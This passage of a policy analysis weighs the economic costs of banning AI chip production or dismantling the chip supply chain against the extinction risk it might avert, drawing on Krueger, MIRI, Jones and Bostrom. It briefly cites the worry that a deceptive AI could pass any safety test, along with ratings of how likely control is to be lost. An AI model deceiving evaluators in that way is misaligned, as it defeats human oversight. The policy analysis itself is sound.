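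Closing every fab with an EUV machine would be a much bigger loss. Processes of 5 nanometres and finer brought in 69% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Phone makers could go back to processors like the iPhone 11's, which TSMC made in 2019 on a 7-nanometre process without EUV. Most people would find such a phone good enough, as Krueger suggests, but there might not be enough processors. TSMC's 7-nanometre lines earned about $4.7 billion in the quarter, less than half of what phone makers spent at the company. Those lines also already have customers. Older wafers cost less, so the gap in capacity is smaller than the gap in revenue, but makers of laptops and servers would want the same lines.

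TSMC could convert closed fabs to 7-nanometre production, but the converted fabs could also make AI chips. Nvidia's A100, which OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4, was a 7-nanometre chip. Memory might also become more expensive, because the leading manufacturers now use EUV for their newest ordinary memory.

The *AI 2040* reader who proposed destroying the fabs and the best EUV machines expected a huge stock market crash but no huge effects outside the AI industry. That would be about right for a ban on AI chips alone, but the reader's plan would also close the fabs that make new phone and laptop processors, so its effects outside the AI industry would be considerably larger. Owners could reduce these effects by keeping devices longer. If everyone who now replaces a phone after three years waited six, the world would need half as many new phones.

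Krueger's suggestion of reversing a decade of progress would take phones back further, to about the iPhone 7. Its 16-nanometre processor measured 125 square millimetres, so a wafer holds about 500 of them. Replacing the roughly 1.2 billion phones sold each year would take about 2.5 million wafers, around a seventh of TSMC's total capacity in 2024. TSMC says demand for much of its older capacity is weak, so it might have some room for phone chips. But it would still have to expand its 16-nanometre lines greatly, and phone makers would have to redesign their chips and software for them.

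If governments closed the 28-nanometre lines too, the harm would spread well beyond electronics. Cars bring in only 4% of TSMC's revenue, but a carmaker cannot sell a car with a chip missing. During the 2021 chip shortage, the consultancy AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would build 7.7 million fewer vehicles that year and lose $210 billion in sales, which is more than TSMC's current annual revenue. TSMC would also have to give up the older-generation capacity it is adding in Japan for image sensors and in Germany for cars and industry.

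Electricity would become more available only if governments also switched off existing AI chips. If each H100-equivalent needs about 700 watts including cooling, the 33 million that existed in mid-2026 use about 23 gigawatts. The American share of that is about 3% of average US electricity consumption. Freeing it would make a difference near large data centres but have little effect on most household bills.

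### Spending, output and share prices

Spending on AI hardware is approaching $1 trillion a year, and companies plan to keep spending heavily. Analysts expected TSMC alone to invest an average of $75 billion in 2027, 张 reports. Not all of this spending should be counted as a cost of a ban. If Microsoft cancels a data centre before construction starts, it keeps the money, and the builders and electricians can work on something else. The world loses whatever the data centre would have produced. If Microsoft has already signed a lease and must pay rent on an empty building, the rent moves from Microsoft to the landlord.

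Money already spent on fabs and data centres is gone with or without a ban. A ban would destroy the value of their future use, which might be more or less than they cost. If cheaper memory cut Samsung's quarterly profit by $40 billion, buyers of phones and computers would be $40 billion better off. Adding together Samsung's lost profits, cancelled data centres and lower share prices would therefore count some losses twice and treat many transfers as losses.

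A halt would reduce American output by less than it reduced American spending on AI chips and data centres, because GDP counts only what a country produces itself. When an American company buys a chip made in Taiwan, the part of the price that pays for manufacturing counts towards Taiwan's GDP. Apart from any damage to the financial system and the lost uses of AI, the United States would at first lose mainly the income from designing chips and building data centres. Taiwan and South Korea, which make much of the equipment, would lose more relative to the size of their economies.

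A fall in TSMC's share price in October 2026 gives a small-scale indication of the financial effects. Its American shares fell by almost 3% in overnight trading around its earnings call that month, although its profit had risen 69% in a year and it expected sales to rise again in the fourth quarter. Investors were worried about the returns on AI spending and about how companies would finance it, as 张 reports. The shares soon recovered most of the loss, but at TSMC's market value that month, a 3% fall comes to about $63 billion. A ban on AI chip production would cause a bigger fall, because it would end AI chip sales rather than just make investors doubt them.

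Whether a fall in share prices causes a deep recession depends largely on debt. The Nasdaq lost 78% of its value between March 2000 and October 2002, yet the American recession of 2001 was mild. The collapse in house prices after 2006 did far more harm because banks and households had borrowed heavily against housing. AI companies used to pay for data centres mostly out of profits, but they increasingly borrow. Shares and bonds in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell sharply in October, as 张 reports. If a ban left such companies with chips they could not use and loans they could not repay, lenders would bear part of the loss. Governments could limit the damage by halting production before they decommissioned existing chips, since the owners could keep earning money from those chips, and scarcity might even make them more valuable.

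### What compensation would cost

Krueger wants governments to buy out the companies they close. TSMC was worth about $2.1 trillion on 8 October, according to 권, or about 22 times its annualized third-quarter profit. If its shares fell by a quarter before a buyout, the price would be about $1.6 trillion. Nvidia first passed $5 trillion in October 2025. Buying TSMC at $2.1 trillion and Nvidia at $5 trillion would cost about $7 trillion, more than a fifth of annual US output. ASML, Broadcom and the memory makers would probably add trillions more.

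Those sums are too high for a ban on AI chips alone, because TSMC would keep its other customers. A third of its October value would be $700 billion. The fair amount could be higher, since investors pay mainly for future growth and most of TSMC's growth comes from AI. But a government that paid for five years of lost profits would owe only about $160 billion, if AI brings in a third of TSMC's profit.

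Decommissioning existing chips would add their cost. At the H100's original price of $34,000, 33 million H100-equivalents would cost $1.1 trillion. But Epoch AI estimates that chips offer 30% more computing power for the money each year. At that rate, the same computing power would have cost about $12,000 per H100-equivalent in 2026, or about $400 billion in all. Governments would pay more if they adopted Krueger's idea of offering a mark-up for unaccounted-for chips.

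The price would also depend on the date governments used to value the shares. Shares would fall as soon as investors thought a ban was likely, so paying the market price on the day of the ban would be much cheaper than paying the price from a year earlier. A credible promise to pay the earlier price would keep shares from falling as far.

Governments might not have to pay compensation if they only halt production. In 1887 the US Supreme Court upheld a Kansas ban on making beer, although the state paid nothing to a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value. Seizing fabs or chips would still require compensation. Other countries have their own rules. Even where compensation isn't required, it would give owners less reason to fight a ban.

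Compensation is a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders, so it should not be added to the lost output. It would still be hard to finance. If governments borrowed $7 trillion at 4%, they would pay $280 billion a year in interest, about one and a half times TSMC's annualized third-quarter sales.

### Taiwan

Taiwan depends on chips more than any other economy that a ban would affect. At the third-quarter rate, TSMC makes about $110 billion a year in operating profit, equal to more than a tenth of Taiwan's roughly $900 billion economy. That figure excludes wages and the Taiwanese companies that assemble AI servers. TSMC also made up about two-fifths of the value of Taiwan's main share index in 2025, so a collapse in its shares would hurt many households and pension funds.

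Finland had a milder version of this problem. Nokia accounted for about 4% of Finnish output in 2000, and the decline of its phone business after 2007 contributed to years of stagnation. Taiwan would lose about the same share of its output if TSMC lost only its AI business, and several times as much if the company closed. This would free up some electricity, since TSMC used about 8% of the island's supply in 2023, but that would offset little of the loss.

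The effect on Taiwan's security is harder to judge. The belief that chips protect the island dates back at least to the journalist Craig Addison's 2001 book *Silicon Shield*, which argued that a war would cut off electronics that both China and the United States need. The American interest has grown since then, and 张 reports that customers in North America provide 79% of TSMC's revenue. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or a tenth of its annual output, partly because chip supplies would be lost. If TSMC had already closed, a war would do less economic damage, and other countries would have less reason to prevent one.

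Chips may not protect Taiwan much. China claimed the island long before it had a chip industry, and its leaders might accept a severe economic loss for unification. When China fired missiles near Taiwan in 1996, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups, although TSMC was then a young company that few Americans had heard of. American export controls have also reduced what China can buy from TSMC, so China has less to lose than it did when Addison wrote.

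In *Broken Nest* (2021), Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed that Taiwan deter an invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's facilities if China invaded. Taiwan would lose this deterrent if the fabs were dismantled in peacetime. The loss may be small, however, because captured fabs would soon stop working without foreign parts, software and engineers, so China could not expect to gain a working chip industry by invading.

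A ban on AI chips alone would leave in place most of whatever protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry, since the world would still need TSMC for phones, laptops and servers. Some of that dependence may shift away from Taiwan even without a ban. TSMC has committed $265 billion to fabs and packaging plants in Arizona, though it also plans 13 more plants in Taiwan over the next several years.

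## How proponents and critics weigh safety against lost uses

A government that wanted to stop dangerous AI could dismantle the chip industry, or it could choose a monitored halt and keep AI chips in use under inspection. Dismantling is justified only if it is better than doing nothing and also reduces the risk of catastrophe enough, compared with a monitored halt, to make up for the additional AI services and industry it would destroy.

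### A worked example

Let Δp be the extra reduction in the chance of catastrophe, V the value of what a catastrophe would destroy, and L the extra loss. Dismantling is the better choice if

Δp × V > L

If dismantling the chip supply chain costs the world 1% of its output each year for 20 years, beyond the cost of a monitored halt, the extra loss is about $24 trillion, based on world output of roughly $120 trillion a year. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people and each life is valued at $1 million, the loss of life would be valued at $8,000 trillion. To justify the extra cost, dismantling would then have to cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.3 percentage points more than a monitored halt would, for example to 1.7% instead of 2%.

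The 1% figure is an assumption, but not a far-fetched one. A survey-based estimate of AI's value to American consumers, $183 billion a year, is about 0.6% of American output, and dismantling the supply chain would also hurt employers and the chip industry. The value of a life is based on what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reports that American agencies value a life at about $10 million, nearly 120 times the country's output per person. The same multiple of world output per person would be about $1.8 million.

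The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Extra risk cut needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 |
| Loss of 0.2% of output a year | 0.06 |
| Loss of 5% of output a year | 1.5 |
| Growth one percentage point slower for 20 years | 3.4 |
| $10 million per life | 0.03 |
| $300,000 per life | 1.0 |
| 3% discount rate, catastrophe otherwise in year 10 | 0.3 |
| 7% discount rate, catastrophe otherwise in year 20 | 0.6 |
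| 50% chance that the ban fails early and the losses continue | 0.6 |
| 90% chance that the ban fails early and the losses continue | 3.0 |

Discounting affects the comparison less than one might expect, because it reduces the weight of both the future losses from a halt and a future catastrophe. The comparison depends much more on how far a halt would slow growth, since that loss builds up every year.

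Whether dismantling could reduce the risk of catastrophe by the extra 0.3 percentage points depends mostly on how well a monitored halt would work. Suppose a monitored halt has a 50% chance of breaking down, a breakdown has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and dismantling would prevent a tenth of those catastrophes. Dismantling would then reduce the risk by an extra 0.5 points, which is enough. If the monitored halt had only a 10% chance of breaking down, the extra reduction would be 0.1 points, which is not enough. Any new danger from dismantling, such as a hidden project that no other country has the chips to match, must be subtracted from these reductions.

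*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to expect agreements to pause AI development to break down if chip production continues. In its model, two rival countries pause development but keep adding chips. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of cheating to catch up with the leader. After two years it would need less than six, because it would have more chips. The leader would have less time to respond and would have to pay for closer monitoring. In the main example, the agreement stops being worthwhile for both countries after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

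The numbers are illustrative. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, but the actual stock of AI chips takes almost nine months to double. The model also supports halting production more than dismantling the supply chain, because if nobody added chips, the time available to respond would not shrink, even if every fab remained.

### Why MIRI would keep the chips

MIRI's researchers chose the more permissive design even though they consider the danger serious. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable and points out that governments already take strict measures against risks hundreds of times less likely. The researchers chose this design because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and expect inspectors to catch forbidden training. The treaty notes on If Anyone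 Builds It say that the draft lets chip production continue because the chips might bring large benefits.

The notes also give a diplomatic reason against dismantling. Members could make and own AI chips without other countries acting against them, which would encourage governments to join, and dismantling would remove that incentive. If an agreement would cut the risk by eight percentage points, and insisting on dismantling made an agreement ten percentage points less likely, insisting would add 0.8 points of risk. This is more than twice the extra cut that dismantling needs in the worked example.

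Monitoring may add little to what chip buyers pay. Astral Codex Ten guesses that Plan A's chip rules would raise prices by a few percent. Since the price of computing power falls about 30% a year, a 3% increase would cancel around a month of that decline. A monitored halt would give up more, because it would also prevent new models.

MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists "slow AI benefits" among the drawbacks of a halt and says a halt is not a complete strategy. But of the four paths it compares, it rates only a halt as having a low risk of losing control of AI. It rates that risk as medium if countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects, and high under an American national project or light regulation. These ratings are the researchers' judgments, and a reader who doubts that superintelligence would escape control has no reason to accept them.

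### Krueger's case for stopping now

Krueger considers human extinction "more likely than not" if governments do not change course, according to Mattila, and thinks ending the production of advanced AI chips would be the most robust way to stop the race. For someone who puts the risk above 50%, cutting it by an extra 0.3 percentage points removes less than a hundredth of the danger. For that person, even a small doubt about inspectors would justify a large economic loss.

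Krueger gives two main reasons for stopping soon. First, nobody knows how capable AI can get before it becomes dangerous. Progress has repeatedly surprised researchers, and a better learning method could arrive suddenly. Second, waiting makes stopping harder, because AI companies grow richer, other businesses come to depend on them, and the number of chips keeps rising. A stop would also take time to arrange, since the United States would have to decide on it, agree terms with China and then bring in everyone else.

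Some safety researchers would rather pause later, when AI is more capable and they would have better models to study. Krueger replies that they would have to know where the danger begins, stop before reaching it, and make sure that nobody took away their ability to stop in the meantime.

This is a good argument against waiting, but it supports an early monitored halt as much as an early dismantling. MIRI's researchers accept both of Krueger's reasons and differ from him mainly in how much they trust inspections. The hardwired pause suggests that Krueger, too, now gives more weight to the lost uses.

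### Reasons to reject a halt

People who think the danger is tiny can reject both policies without a detailed calculation. If the whole risk is 0.2%, even a perfect ban cannot cut it by 0.3 percentage points. But Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. Nobody can check such estimates against past cases, however, and researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to answer surveys.

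Others accept the danger but think researchers need advanced models to make AI safe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" once researchers can examine the system they are worried about instead of a weaker predecessor. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) puts the choice into a formula. A month's pause reduces the total risk if

m × A > w

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the later danger which that knowledge helps to reduce, and w is the danger of living with existing AI for another month. If research achieves nothing, m is zero and the pause only adds exposure.

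Decommissioning AI chips would switch off most AI, so w would be close to zero and waiting would be fairly safe. But researchers would have few models to study, so m might also be small, and the world could wait for decades without learning how to build superintelligence safely. A monitored halt would leave researchers today's models, though not the stronger ones that Bostrom has in mind.

One critic of Krueger's plan fears that dismantling the chip supply chain would do so much damage that society could no longer advance technologically. This seems unlikely if governments stop only AI chip production, since other computers would keep improving. It is more plausible if they close fabs going back to the 28-nanometre generation.

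A ban could also last far longer than its supporters intended. Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011 led to the closure of all its nuclear plants, although scientists lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research within about a year. Bostrom compares leaders under a ban to a swimmer who keeps putting off entering cold water. Each time the date for building superintelligence arrives, they may prefer to wait a little longer, since no other country would go ahead without them under a worldwide ban. Critics add that a deceptive AI could pass any safety test, so officials might never get proof that AI was safe.

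Dismantling the chip supply chain would extend any such delay only by the time needed to rebuild it. A permanent ban would require governments to keep refusing to start rebuilding, and those governments could also refuse to lift a monitored halt.

### How much risk is worth taking

Economists have asked when a society should accept some risk of extinction in return for what AI could offer. This is the comparison between a halt and no halt. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but has a one-time chance of killing everyone. Society should use it if the risk is below

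δ* = 1 − U₀ / U₁

where U₀ is total welfare without AI and U₁ is total welfare with AI if everyone survives.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists measure with a number called γ. When γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption is worth the same whether they are rich or poor. When γ is 2 or more, consumption can improve life only up to a limit, and people in rich countries are already fairly close to it. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting in Jones's model.

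| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% |

Jones prefers values of γ above 1, partly because at 1 or below society would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. With γ at 2, a 10% risk of extinction is far too high to accept for wealth alone, but acceptable if AI also halves the death rate. Longer life justifies more risk than wealth does because each extra year is worth about as much as the last, while additional purchases, such as a third car, are worth less and less.

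Other assumptions matter as much as γ. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner set γ at 1.5 and let AI raise growth to 30% a year, yet found that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%. They also found that if nobody could stop AI, people should be willing to give up at least 10% of their consumption every year to avoid the danger, even at the low risk that Yann LeCun accepts.

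Houlden (2024) extended the model in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* by adding the option of a pause. A correction in August 2025 fixed an error in the code, and the new results favor a pause in some cases.

Jones (2025) estimates how much to spend on reducing extinction risk if AI development continues. If that risk is 1% over ten years and spending could halve it, the best amount is 15.8% of output a year. Counting as many future people as are alive today raises this to 29.5%. In a third of ten million simulations with other assumptions, the best amount was zero, because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it.

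The 15.8% figure looks too high given the paper's own value of life. Over ten years, it would cost about $134,000 per American and lower the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth only $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to count ten years of lost consumption as only one. Jones's simpler calculation is more reliable. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, or about 12% of output a year for ten years. A ban could therefore justify very large losses if it removed such a risk, but not if it barely reduced it.

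### Lives lost through delay

About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might find ways to save many of them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. He counts only people now alive and assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would therefore raise average life expectancy if the chance x of killing everyone satisfied

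(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, x would have to be below 33%.

The 97% comes from a choice between launching now and never launching. Bostrom also considers waiting while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

where p is the initial risk, r is the rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after superintelligence. When the formula gives a negative number, the best delay is zero. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at about 0.07%, which gives these results.

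| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No delay | No delay | 1.6 years |
| 50% | No delay | 9 years | 4 years |
| 90% | 26 years | 15 years | 5 years |

If research progresses slowly, waiting is worthwhile only when the initial risk is very high, and if it progresses quickly, a short wait is enough. Bostrom's more detailed models add discounting and risk aversion, which lengthen the delays somewhat. He suggests developing advanced AI quickly and then pausing briefly before using it widely. Most of the delays in the table are shorter than the time a dismantled chip industry might need just to rebuild.

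The formula overstates how many people would die during a short delay. A death rate of 2.5% would mean 200 million deaths in the first year, but 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million, or about 0.8% of the population. With the lower rate, an initial risk of 10% that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting about four and a half years instead of not waiting at all.

A monitored halt and dismantling both postpone superintelligence, so lives lost through delay count against both, and count more heavily against dismantling only if it makes the delay longer. For someone who expects superintelligence to end nearly all deaths, each extra year of delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points. If rebuilding the supply chain added ten years, dismantling would have to cut the risk by about eight points more than a halt would, far more than the 0.3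 points needed to make up for lost output. The eight-point figure would be smaller if governments began rebuilding before the safety research was finished, or if superintelligence turned out to be less useful in medicine.

Bostrom says the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any policy. On LessWrong, a commenter objected that it leaves out almost all the moral and practical problems and that people will quote it in favour of speed anyway. Bostrom replied that it could be one part of a more complete view. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström rejects what he sees as the paper's case for faster AI. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

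### Counting future generations

In his preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on GreaterWrong, Bostrom says he left out the case for minimising the risk of human extinction. On that view, the loss from a catastrophe would also include everyone who might have lived later. If future people mattered ten times as much in total as everyone alive today, V would be eleven times as large, and the extra cut in the worked example would fall from 0.3 points to less than 0.03. A few decades of delay would also matter much less, because most of the people counted would be born after it ended.

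But a permanent ban could harm future generations too. Suppose a world that never built superintelligence would have half the long-run value of one that built it safely. If dismantling made a permanent ban one percentage point more likely, that would cancel the benefit of reducing extinction risk by half a percentage point. Someone who cares mainly about the distant future could therefore support dismantling because it lowers the risk of extinction, or oppose it because it might lead to a permanent ban.

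Jones found a similar reversal. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. Births continue at the same rate in that version, so longer lives also increase the population. Jones notes that many people think a 10% chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. The two are equally bad in the model, so its acceptable risks may be too high.

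### Which disagreements are about facts

Krueger and MIRI's researchers both want to prevent superintelligence for now, and they disagree mostly about facts. Trial inspections of working data centres could show whether monitoring is as reliable as MIRI hopes. Other factual questions are how large the danger is, how useful today's models are for safety research, and how likely a temporary ban is to become permanent. No experiment can safely settle how large the danger is.

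Bostrom and MIRI could agree on all of this and still disagree. If both put the risk at 10% and expected superintelligence to cure ageing, Bostrom's calculation for people now alive could favour an early launch, while MIRI would refuse the risk. They would disagree about how to weigh longer lives for people now alive against the survival of humanity, which is a question of values. The discount rate and the weight given to future people also depend partly on values. Economists can measure γ from people's choices, but using those choices to decide a gamble with everyone's life requires a further judgment.

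Another question of values is whose gains and losses should count most. Bostrom observes that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from early superintelligence and the least to lose. But poor people could also lose their income to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) shows that sufficiently risk-averse households might choose to stop AI even if its total benefits exceeded its costs, because they own little of the AI industry and cannot insure themselves against losing their place in the economy. If they could buy a share of AI's profits, they would no longer stop AI that was worth building overall, as long as stopping it cost little.

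Governments may weigh only the effects on their own countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) concludes that a moratorium can serve a state's self-interest when the cost of losing control of AI exceeds the expected benefits of geopolitical supremacy. The further reduction in risk needed to make dismantling worthwhile would still vary widely between countries. If each country values a life at 120 times its annual output per person, one that loses 1% of its output for 20 years would need the risk to fall by a further 0.17 percentage points or so. Taiwan could lose a tenth of its output if TSMC closed, so over the same period it would need a further reduction of about 1.7 percentage points, unless other countries paid for the loss.
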